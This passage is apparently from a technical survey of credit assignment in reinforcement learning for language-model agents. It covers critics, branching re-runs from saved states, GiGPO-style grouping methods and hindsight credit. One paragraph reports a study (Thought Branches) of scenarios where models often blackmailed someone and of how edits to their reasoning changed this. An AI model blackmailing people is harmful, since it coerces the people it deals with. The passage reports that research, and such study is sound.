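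They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did hardly better than guessing, which would succeed one time in five. Estimates from a few continuations identified the best step much more often, so the steps differed enough for a better method to tell them apart.

The critic's error grew as the answer progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Monte Carlo estimates, by contrast, became more accurate towards the end because the outcome was more settled by then.

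A critic can achieve a small error at early steps by predicting the task's average pass rate, so a small error doesn't show that it credits setup actions correctly. In the example where the agent needs the keys, the value after turn 2 is 0.70 in a tenth of attempts and 0.533 in the rest. A critic that always predicts 0.55 has an average error of only 0.03, but it gives opening the file no one-step credit.

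Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates of value, sampling nine continuations from each reasoning step. It credits each step with the change in estimated value. It reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models on both datasets. On MATH, each update of the 7-billion-parameter model took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but the model matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two thirds of the time. The smaller model needed nine times fewer updates and a third of the time.

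Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, since they left PPO's other settings unchanged. But their PPO runs used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. VinePPO uses the change in value over one step, which also removes random variation from later steps. The experiment therefore shows that good one-step credit beats the final score minus a poor baseline, but not how much of the gain came from more accurate values.

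### Critics that barely react within an answer

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its attempts, and tested the critic on about 5,000 intermediate states from maths problems. The critic's average error on unseen problems was 0.161. Using the group's mean score as the prediction for every state gave an error of 0.164, so the critic was only slightly more accurate.

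Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so even a perfect critic would show an average error of about 0.09 at states with a value of 0.5. This noise makes the two methods look more alike than they are, but it can't explain why the critic's predictions stayed close to the group mean. A broader test used a 3-billion-parameter model on five sets of problems covering maths, science, general knowledge and programming. On every set, the critic was more accurate than one sampled continuation and less accurate than the average of two.

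Li and colleagues call this failure value flattening. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO, the critic got better at separating good answers from bad ones as training went on, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Explained variance can therefore rise while the critic becomes less useful for crediting individual steps.

They trace part of the flattening to the training target, which is the same final score R at every token. If vₜ is the prediction at token t, v̄ the average prediction over the answer and T the number of tokens, the critic's loss on one answer is

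(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the optimal prediction at each state would still be its true value, because that is the average target there. With limited data, the critic has to learn small differences between states from targets that don't vary within any one answer. Neighbouring states also share nearly all their text, so their updates are similar and tend to move their predictions together.

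Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a maze game where the critic's predictions can be compared with the true values. With the training settings fixed, the predictions became flatter and less accurate as the maze grew. This is a reason for concern because an agent working on real software can reach far more states than any of these mazes contain, though a maze is only loosely comparable to real software.

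### TPPO's test of direction

Even more basically, the critic's prediction should rise when the agent's chances rise. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at five points during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths. At each point, they took 512 answers and sampled 128 continuations from each of nine positions between 10% and 90% of the way through each answer. They checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value from one position to the next.

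The standard critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by almost 4 points.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the Monte Carlo values. At the last checkpoint, about a third of the changes in the comparison were smaller than one standard error, so even a perfect critic would have agreed with them less than 100% of the time. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement, because in a separate test with the policy held fixed, the standard critic was right only 51.2% of the time on changes larger than one standard error.

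TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, makes the critic predict changes and add them up. The method follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the agent's next action in state s and s′ is the state that follows, then

logit V(s′) − logit V(s) = log [ P(a | s, pass) / P(a | s, fail) ]

where logit V is log(V/(1 − V)). The formula assumes that the action fully determines the next state, as it does when a model adds a token to its answer. An action raises the value if it is more common in attempts that go on to pass from that state than in attempts that go on to fail.

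In the example where the agent needs the keys, it opens the file in 12.7% of passing attempts and 6.7% of failing ones. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 0.65, which is also the difference between the logits of 0.70 and 0.55. A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token and converts the running total into a probability. It still trains only on final scores, so the individual numbers may not match the true changes.

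This critic is more accurate than the standard one, but still only slightly better than chance. With the policy fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard critic. On changes larger than one standard error, its accuracy was 53.9%. During full training, it was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the standard critic at the last four checkpoints.

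The trained models improved much more. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.5% with PPO to 45.9% with TPPO for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter one. These runs also used λ = 1, and a better baseline can help a lot by reducing noise. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a critic credits individual steps correctly.

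Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the advantage agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often under TPPO. This adds little evidence about the critic's accuracy, because the sign barely depends on the prediction. At λ = 1 the advantage is the final score minus the prediction, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives every pass a positive advantage and every failure a negative one. The signs can disagree only if the standard critic predicts a value outside that range, or if all the continuations had the same result as the original answer.

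### Evidence from agents and early turns

Few Monte Carlo tests of critics cover agents with many turns, and none appear to cover an agent's first few turns. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on multi-turn scientific programming, but tested the critic's predictions only on maths. The earliest position they sampled was 10% of the way through an answer, and Li and colleagues started at 5%. Both positions are later than the start of turn 2 in a 40-turn episode, which comes after only 2.5% of the turns.

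The best available figures for long episodes are explained variances. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a Linux terminal for 300 turns or more, with a critic of the same size. They trained the critic first for a period, and its explained variance then settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

The reward makes these figures hard to interpret. Each attempt's reward was the number of checks it passed divided by 20. Half the tasks had four checks or fewer, while the largest had about 35. A critic could explain much of the variance by roughly estimating the number of checks from the task's instructions, without tracking what the agent did. The run also used λ = 1, so it didn't depend on the critic to judge single turns.

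One reason for the lack of tests is how long they take. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason and choose one action. At that speed, finishing a 40-turn episode from turn 2 takes two to four minutes, so running 128 continuations from a single state takes four to eight hours of model time. *ProAct* instead lets a random policy finish the episodes, which is fast but measures the random policy's expected return rather than the model's. A random policy would be unlikely to use access keys correctly, so opening the key file would look worthless.

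The procedure is feasible on simpler tasks, though. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) restarted agents from identical intermediate states to compare models before and after training, and grouped the states by turn. The same saved states would also work for testing a critic, which the paper didn't do.

### Can a critic be made good enough?

Pretraining the critic has the clearest benefit. In an earlier run by Yang and colleagues, an untrained critic started with an explained variance of −33.6, and its explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. In the run with a pretrained critic, explained variance was never negative. The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

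*S3AC* (2026) made a closer comparison, using a 35-billion-parameter model. A critic pretrained on attempts from several policies of different strengths started out more accurate than one pretrained only on the initial policy's attempts. The second critic later narrowed the gap, but the run with the first critic learned faster and finished with better performance. Varied attempts can also help with setup actions, because the critic can learn from them what happens when a more capable agent uses the access it gains.

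The evidence for using larger critics is weaker. In *Knowing When to Ask*, the critic's explained variance ended at 0.79 with 7 billion parameters and 0.76 with 3 billion, but the agents also differed in size. In *VETTA*, agents still did well on household and shopping tasks when the critic kept only its first layers. Neither result shows whether a larger critic is better at recognising a useful setup action.

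The evidence for better training targets is stronger. *Start Classifying* (2026) has the critic spread its prediction over a range of possible values and trains it on smoothed targets. This improved the Brier score, a measure of squared error, by 19.4% on partial answers to competition maths problems, with 256 continuations of each answer as the reference. The standard critic was least accurate at states where the agent would probably fail, which it rated too highly. The agent's accuracy on a search task also rose, from 44.9% to 47.1%, but the paper measured the critic's errors only on maths.

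Li and colleagues instead train the critic at three or four widely spaced positions in each answer. The smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on maths rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, and the critic's squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at positions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer. But those are the positions where the critic was trained, so the lower error is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in the first few turns. An agent developer who copied the method exactly would not train the critic directly at turn 2.

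Critics can clearly be good enough to serve as baselines. The evidence that they can assign one-step credit is much weaker, since the best measured critic gets the direction of a change right only a little more than half the time. Better critics also don't always lead to better agents. In smaller runs by Yang and colleagues, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat.

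### A checklist for setup actions

Saved attempts alone can't show whether a critic's credit for a setup action is right. In the surveying example, the critic without the survey in its input predicted 0.44 before the agent opened the useless key file and 0.60 afterwards. The attempts that opened the file passed 60% of the time, which matches the second prediction. But the agent also passes 60% of new continuations from the state just before it opened the file, so the first prediction was too low and the critic was wrong to credit opening the file.

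An auditor can measure the average error without running hundreds of continuations per state. With 100 pairs of states, before and after the action, and 16 continuations from each state, the standard error of the average change is about 0.018, which is small enough to detect a false credit of 0.16. An error of 0.01 can still matter over a long run, but measuring it with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 40,000 continuations in total.

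1. Find λ and γ in the code, and check whether a step is a token or a turn. If both are 1, the critic's errors add noise but no bias.
2. Check that the critic reads everything the agent reads, including its earlier plans and the output of its commands.
3. Calculate explained variance on held-out attempts for each early turn, after removing differences between tasks. A value at or below zero is a reason to stop.
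4. Save states before and after the setup action in at least 100 attempts. Compare the average change in the critic's prediction with the average change in the Monte Carlo value.
5. Repeat step 4 with an action known to be useless and with one known to help only much later. The critic should give the first almost no credit and the second most of its true advantage.
6. Sample several alternative commands from the same early state and check how often the critic prefers the best one. This needs 100 or more continuations per command, and many more if the commands differ by only a few points.
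7. Repeat the tests later in training, because the standard critic in Wang and colleagues' test got worse with time.

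## Testing an action by re-running episodes from the same state

The most direct way to test whether a setup action helps is to restore the state just before it, run many episodes with the action and many with an alternative, and compare the success rates. Zhang's survey uses this intervention to define credit. In the surveying example, the test would show that opening the useless key file has no effect, whereas comparing pass rates across all attempts suggested a gain of 18 points.

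### How many episodes it takes

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. That means the test will pick up a real effect of that size four times out of five. Each branch then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

episodes. For a five-point effect near 50% success, this is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 episodes per branch. The needed key file has an effect of 16.7 points and takes only about 130. A one-point effect takes about 39,000.

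At the earlier estimate of two to four minutes per episode, 3,140 episodes take 100 to 200 hours of model time, though they can run in parallel. Spreading the episodes over many saved states, with equal numbers from both branches in each state, reduces the number needed. If half the states have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, comparing the branches within each state takes about 565 episodes per branch, because differences between states don't affect the comparison.

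*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the test to score models that diagnose failed agent runs. A diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action. The original agent then continues five times from the new action and, as a placebo, five times from the action it originally took. With so few continuations, the difference between the two sets can have a standard error of up to 32 points for a single step, so the scores are meaningful only as averages over many runs.

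The placebo is essential because a failed agent often succeeds on a second try. If an auditor restarts a failed attempt at turn 2 with a different but equally useless action, the agent may pass 55% of the time, and the new action will appear to have fixed the failure. As Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay*, re-running from an early irrelevant step also gives the agent another chance at the decisive step later on. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which re-running still clearly changes the outcome.

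An average effect near zero can also result from large effects that cancel. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents outdated observations in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, then compared continuing as normal with looking around again. The average effect is the share of tasks that succeeded only when the agent looked again, minus the share that succeeded only when it didn't. They could count both because their agent always chose its most probable next token, so each branch had one outcome. With random sampling, two branches that each have a 50% chance of success will differ half the time by luck. An auditor then has to compare success rates in different kinds of states. This is worth doing because training can make an action more common where it helps and rarer where it harms.

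### Environments that can't be restored

Some software can save and reload its complete state, but ALFWorld can't, so *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) resets the task and replays the recorded actions up to the chosen point. This works only if the same actions always produce the same results and any outside state can be reset too. Canale and Soulis check that the replay reproduces every observation byte for byte before they change anything.

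Small omissions from a snapshot can spoil the comparison. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulator in which some levels require objects to stay in contact for a certain time, so its snapshots have to include how long the objects have been touching as well as their positions.

*Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and branching agents' environments, captures remote state as well as local files. But when it rolls an environment back, it keeps the agent's memory of failed attempts. This helps the agent recover from mistakes, but a causal test requires the agent to have the same memory in both branches.

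Actions that acquire resources or access are especially hard to undo. If the agent has used a key to log in to a live service, restoring its sandbox won't reverse what happened on the service. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. The result then depends on the simulation. If a simulated service accepted the key but returned no useful data, the key would look worthless.

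### Choosing what to compare

Forcing an agent to take an action it wouldn't have chosen can give a misleading result. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models often blackmailed someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences copied from other contexts, had small and unstable effects. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model produced them itself at that point, and some eliminated the blackmail. The study edited reasoning rather than commands, but an agent may similarly ignore a key file it had no reason to open.

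A better method is to have the agent redo turn 2 many times and sort the results by whether it opened the file. If it opens the file 10% of the time, this takes about ten tries per opening, each only one turn long. But the agent usually writes some reasoning before its command. If it decides to be careful and then opens the file, the decision to be careful may itself improve its later work, and the measured effect of opening the file will include that improvement. Saving the state after the reasoning avoids this, but by then the agent may have nearly settled on a command, so testing the alternative would again mean forcing it.

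The measured effect also depends on which action replaces the original one. Suppose that when the agent doesn't open the key file, it reads a failing test half the time and does something less useful the other half. It then passes 60% of the time after reading the test and 46.7% of the time after the less useful action. Opening the file leads to a pass 70% of the time, so its effect is 10 percentage points against the first alternative and about 23 against the second. To explain what training reinforced, the auditor should use the agent's own mix of alternatives, which gives the 16.7 points in the original example.

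Macar and colleagues also found that ideas they removed from the reasoning often came back later. Similarly, an agent that skips the file at turn 2 may open it at turn 9. Blocking the file for the whole episode would show whether the agent needs it at all, but not whether the rewards in training favoured opening it at turn 2.

Some actions help only in combination. Suppose the keys are useless without a certain software package, and having both raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%. If the agent later installs the package in a tenth of attempts, opening the key file raises the pass rate by only two percentage points. If it always installs the package, the increase is 20 points. Each result is correct for the policy that produced it, but the two-point result would badly underestimate how strongly training could reinforce opening the key file if the agent came to install the package more often.

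Testing each action while holding the other fixed would credit each with the full 20 points. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages an action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be added. It gives each action 10 points. In an artificial problem where a failure required two bad steps, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for an irrelevant one. The Shapley value divides responsibility fairly, but it differs from the credit in policy-gradient training, which depends on how often the agent currently takes the other action.

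### Reusing episodes that meet in the same state

Running thousands of continuations for every choice would take too much compute during training. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, a method that takes less compute and uses states that several attempts at a task happened to pass through. It scores each action taken from such a state as the return that followed the action minus the average return over all visits to the state, then adds this score to the usual episode-level advantage.

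In an example adapted from the paper, two attempts in WebShop, the simulated online store, reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it for a reward of 1. In the other, the agent clicks through to the next page and eventually fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, opening the first item one step before the purchase has a return of 0.95, opening the second item three steps before the purchase has a return of 0.86, and clicking through to the next page has a return of 0. The average of the three returns is 0.60.

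| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The wrong item gets nearly as much credit as the right one, and without the discount they would get equal credit. Over many attempts, opening the wrong item would also precede some failures, which would lower its average.

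Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with eight attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three seeds, for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 |

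The gains are large for a method that adds about half a second to a six-minute training step. Removing either the step-level or the episode-level advantage made the smaller model clearly worse.

However, GiGPO adds almost nothing for the earliest actions. All eight attempts start in the same state, so at turn 1 the step advantage compares the same eight final scores as the episode advantage, and luck in later turns affects both equally. The only difference is the discount, which mildly penalizes extra turns. GiGPO helps more at later turns, where it compares an attempt with others that reached the same state.

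In the ALFWorld runs, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. Early in training, this was partly because the agent moved in loops. Late in training, the attempts had become so alike that most groups contained six to eight visits to the same state. If every attempt also takes the same action from that state, the group has no alternative to compare it with.

### Why few episodes share a long history

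For a language model, the state includes everything it has read and written, but GiGPO matches only the current state of the environment. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of steps in ALFWorld had a match on the current state alone, but only 19% did when the previous four states also had to match. In WebShop, the share fell from 90% to 9%.

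The decline is steep because the probabilities of matching at each turn multiply. If two attempts have a 70% chance of choosing the same command at each turn, the chance that their first ten commands are identical is about 3%. Their written reasoning will usually differ as early as the first turn.

He et al. describe the advantages from mixed histories as biased. In the surveying example, suppose states are matched regardless of whether the agent began with a survey. After a survey, opening the key file and leaving it closed then both get an average advantage of +0.16. The error therefore adds noise but cancels out of the expected update, as it does with episode-level credit.

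Their method, HGPO, puts each step in several groups that differ in how much of the history must match, and gives the stricter groups more weight. When both methods used a history of up to four earlier states, HGPO raised the smaller model's success rate over GiGPO's from 93.3% to 94.9% on ALFWorld and from 73.2% to 78.1% on WebShop. With the larger model, the average gain was only about 0.1 points. Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed, which suggests that exact matches are too scarce to learn from by themselves.

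### Discounting lucky actions

Small groups also make rare actions look better or worse than they are. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. If GiGPO divides by the standard deviation and applies no discount, it gives B a step advantage of +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, though a single success is weak evidence for B.

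Evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO) makes two corrections. It first groups the attempts by action and moves each action's average towards the state's average, as if the action had two more attempts with average results. This lowers B's estimated success from 1 to 0.917, against a state average of 0.875. ECPO then multiplies the step credit by the share of the variation in outcomes that the choice of action explains, about 2% here. By the paper's main formulas, B's credit is then about +0.03. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the second correction, because ECPO rescales the adjusted averages to a standard spread, which cancels much of the first correction.

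ECPO raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate over GiGPO's from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. The larger model gained 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. With either correction alone, the smaller model reached just under 90% on ALFWorld. ECPO also beat GiGPO with four and with ten attempts per task.

The problem is mostly noise, though Li and colleagues call it a bias. If B had failed, GiGPO would have given it −1.73. The late fluctuations in reward shrank under ECPO, as expected from a method that reduces noise.

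The second correction may do little for useful setup actions. Whether the agent opens the key file it needs explains only about 1% of the variation in outcomes, because so much happens afterwards. In a large group, ECPO would therefore give the step comparison almost no weight and use mainly the episode's score. In a group of eight with mixed results, the measured share of variation is mainly noise. It averages one seventh even when the choice between two actions doesn't affect the outcome.

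Pooling by action can also bias the credit. Suppose again that the match ignores the survey. Attempts that open the key file pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 42% of the time. ECPO therefore gives positive step credit to opening the file and negative credit to leaving it closed, even among attempts that all began with a survey. GiGPO avoids this error because it credits each attempt with its own return.

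### Weighting credit by surprise

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps GiGPO's two kinds of credit but adjusts their proportions at each turn. Its method, GACA, compares the per-token improbability of the agent's response with the average for the episode. The step comparison supplies 75% of the credit for a response of average improbability, and all of the credit for a response at least twice as improbable as the average.

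The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GACA completed 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 81.0% of WebShop tasks. These results are only roughly comparable with those for GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO, because those come from earlier publications and GACA's come from the best checkpoint in a run of 300 updates. At update 150, the model completed 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks.

The paper's own controls are more informative:

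| Mix of credit, ALFWorld, 1.5B model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Episode credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mix (half and half) | 93.1% |
| Mix set by surprise | 96.9% |
| Same weights, randomly assigned to turns | 88.5% |

Assigning the weights to the right turns seems to matter, although a difference of a few points between single training runs could be partly luck. The paper also sampled 32 fresh responses at each of 64 states. The agent's responses disagreed about what to do 18% of the time at the more surprising turn of each pair, compared with 10% at the other. These rates show where the agent is undecided but not where the decision matters, since an agent can be undecided between two useless files.

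If the weight depends on the response, an action that makes no difference can also receive credit on average. After a survey, episode-level credit averages +0.16 whether or not the agent opens the key file, and credit from a comparison among surveying attempts averages zero. Suppose opening the file is surprising enough that the comparison gets 90% of the weight, while for leaving it closed the comparison gets 70%. Credit then averages 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 for opening the file and 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 for leaving it closed. Training would discourage opening the file as if that lowered the pass rate by about three percentage points. After a poor start, the error reverses, and training would encourage opening the file.

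### Letting the agent cite its own turns

GiGPO does less well on long search tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) trained agents to answer difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO scored higher than GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% against 33.3%) but lower with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1% against 27.7%). On GAIA, a set of research questions, a small Gemma model scored 13.3% with GiGPO and 34.3% with GRPO.

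After GiGPO training, the 8-billion-parameter agent never opened a document containing the answer to a test question, whereas after GRPO training it did so for 25% of the questions. It also averaged 6.7 turns instead of 10.8. The discount of 0.95 per turn may have contributed to these differences by rewarding shorter attempts.

Self-Credit matches actions by what they retrieved instead of by the state the agent was in. When the agent runs low on space for its history, it writes a summary and cites the few turns it considers decisive. Training then compares those citations across 16 attempts at the same question. Two searches match if the documents they returned overlap enough.

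Training normally multiplies the advantage of a cited turn in a successful attempt by 1.5. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, the factor is 2.5. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the factor is 1. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, training multiplies the penalty by 1.5 at first and gradually reduces the factor to 1.

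Self-Credit reached 47.0% with the larger model, 5.6 points above the best competing method, and 40.6% with the smaller model, 8.5 points above the best competing method. The test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions, though each result is an average over three seeds. The table shows what happened when Yin and colleagues changed one part.

| Version | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
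| Full method | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| No comparison between attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| No extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| No special rule for mixed outcomes | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| Rescaling applied to all turns | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| Random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

With the 32-billion-parameter model, the agent's citations matched the searches that found answer documents much better than random citations did. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 60%, against 33% for random citations. But comparing successes with failures still measures only association. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, though they acknowledge that opening a document depends on the search that found it. A useless turn that usually follows a good plan could therefore receive the factor of 2.5.

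The rules can also favour useless actions that don't accompany anything good. Suppose the agent passes half its attempts, and only one attempt in the group takes a useless action and cites it. The action gets +1.5 if that attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, which averages to +0.25. Under GRPO's scaling, an action that raised the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points would get the same credit. The rule for mixed outcomes removes this bonus when several attempts cite the action, but it can't when only one does.

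When trained without the extra penalty for repeated failures, the 8-billion-parameter agent searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think this was probably because such behavior earned the credit bonus.

### Why task scores can't settle the question

An incidental action doesn't change the chance of success, so a training method can make it much more common without lowering the benchmark score. Higher scores show that a method learns more from its attempts or learns more stably. They are reasonable evidence that some useful actions got better credit, but very weak evidence that incidental actions got no credit. ECPO, GACA and Self-Credit all improved scores, yet each can give an incidental action nonzero credit on average.

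A better check would compare each method's credit with the results of the branching test. ALFWorld would suit a first test because its episodes are fairly short and an auditor can restore a state by replaying actions. The auditor could add a harmless but useless setup action, make it more common after good starts, and record the average credit it gets relative to the alternatives from the same state. If a method credits the action as though it raised the success rate by five percentage points, about 1,570 continuations per branch would usually be enough to tell a real effect of that size from none.

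## Estimating an action's contribution after the outcome is known

Detecting a five-point effect by restoring a state and running new episodes can take more than 100 hours of model time. Hindsight credit assignment instead uses finished attempts. It compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it is given the outcome. If an agent opens a file in 10% of attempts from some state, but in 13.5% of those that pass, opening the file probably helped.

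### The hindsight formula

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define the hindsight probability h(a | s, Z) as the chance that the agent took action a in state s, given that it went on to earn the return Z. The advantage of the action is then

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z ]

where the average covers episodes that took the action. Suppose the agent opens the file 10% of the time, and passes 70% of the time with it and 50% without it. It then passes 52% of the time overall, and

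h = 0.1 × 0.70 / 0.52 = 0.1346

credit in a passing attempt = 1 − 0.1/0.1346 = 0.257

average credit = 0.70 × 0.257 = 0.18

The true advantage is 0.70 − 0.52, which is also 0.18. The hindsight formula gives no credit after a failing attempt because the return is zero, so it never penalises this useful action for later bad luck. With an ordinary baseline of 0.52, opening the file would get +0.48 after a pass and −0.52 after a failure. The hindsight formula cuts the standard deviation of the action's credit from 0.46 to 0.12.

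For an incidental action, knowing the outcome doesn't change the probability that the action was taken, so h equals π and the bracketed term is zero. The action gets zero credit in every episode, so its probability doesn't drift.

The formula subtracts (π/h) · Z from the return as a baseline. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this baseline doesn't bias the gradient, even though it depends on what happened after the action, which would normally introduce bias.

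The trainer has to learn h, usually by training a classifier on the agent's own episodes to predict the action from the state and the return. Small errors in h matter. For example, suppose an incidental action has a probability of 10%, the agent passes 55% of the time, and the classifier estimates the action's hindsight probability as 10.2%. Training then favours the action as if it raised the pass rate by 1.2 percentage points. Measuring a 10% probability to within 0.2 points (one standard error) takes about 22,500 passing attempts from the same state.

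By Bayes' rule, h/π equals the pass rate after the action divided by the overall pass rate. An accurate hindsight model therefore contains the same information as an accurate comparison of pass rates, and it saves data only if it is easier to learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that it often is, because an environment usually has far fewer actions than states. This reason may not apply to language models, whose actions can be any text.

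The idea was tested on small problems, with results averaged over 100 runs. In one problem, the first action decided whether the final reward was good or bad, but the agent's observations in between were the same either way. A critic that bootstrapped inside the chain couldn't learn good estimates. With random rewards added along the way, the version that conditions on later states performed best. The version that conditions on the return did no better than ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise.

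### When the score gives the action away

The return-based formula assumes that any return the policy can earn remains possible after the action. An action that always fails breaks this condition. If the agent takes such an action 10% of the time and otherwise succeeds half the time, the action's true advantage is −0.45, but the formula gives zero because every return that follows it is zero. The other actions still get +0.05, so training discourages the failing action, but only a tenth as strongly as it should.

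The error is worse when the score reveals which action the agent took. Suppose a small deduction always shows whether the agent opened the file. The hindsight probability of whatever the agent did is then 1, so opening the file gets 0.9 times the return and leaving it closed gets 0.1 times the return. With an average score of 0.55 either way, training would favour opening the useless file as if doing so raised the score by 0.44. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) report in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the return-based estimator is biased in many relevant environments, even with exact hindsight probabilities. A pass-or-fail score is much safer here than one with fine-grained penalties.

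### Baselines that include later luck

Counterfactual credit assignment keeps the ordinary form of the advantage but gives the baseline more information. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a child, Alice, who plays soccer badly in a new city but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Alice couldn't have known this beforehand, so an ordinary baseline assumes an even chance of winning, and the win reinforces her mistakes. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account would have expected the win, so it leaves Alice with almost no credit. The advantage is

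R − V(s, Φ)

where Φ is information from later in the episode.

Suppose the tests depend on an outside service that works in half of all attempts. The agent passes 90% of the time when the service works and 10% when it doesn't. With a single baseline of 0.5, the mean squared advantage is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.9 when the service works and 0.1 when it doesn't, the mean squared advantage is 0.09. The drift of an incidental action scales with the square root of this value, so it falls by 40%.

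Φ must be independent of the action, given the state. In the version of the key-file example where the agent needs the keys, suppose the baseline depends on whether the connected test ran. It predicts 0.70 if the agent opened the file and 0.533 if it didn't. The score minus the baseline averages zero in both cases, so the useful action gets no credit. When the condition holds, Mesnard and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its advantages are no noisier than the ordinary ones.

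They also give a more general formula for information that the action did influence, which multiplies the baseline by π(a | s)/P(a | s, Φ). If Φ is the final return, this becomes the hindsight formula above. Their practical method learns Φ from the episode while training it not to contain information about the agent's actions. This is hard to achieve with a language model, because it reads its earlier commands before writing each new one. Facts that the environment fixes, such as a service outage, are safer choices for Φ.

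*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces a small test of skill and luck. The first action selects one of two branches. In one, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and in the other, a coin toss does. Of the methods tested, only the ordinary advantage and the paper's own method gave zero credit to the last action before the coin toss.

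They also want the first action to get more credit when it leads to the branch where skill matters. But under the random policy in the test, both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the first action doesn't affect the average reward until the agent learns to choose the right last action. Because their method averages over combinations of replaced actions, it can credit an action for its potential. During training, an agent could therefore get credit for gaining access to something it doesn't yet know how to use.

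### Crediting the reward instead of the state

The version of hindsight credit that conditions on a later state has a serious problem with language-model agents, because that state includes the transcript, which records every earlier action. The hindsight probability of the action the agent took is therefore always 1, whether or not the action mattered. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this estimator is identical to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state.

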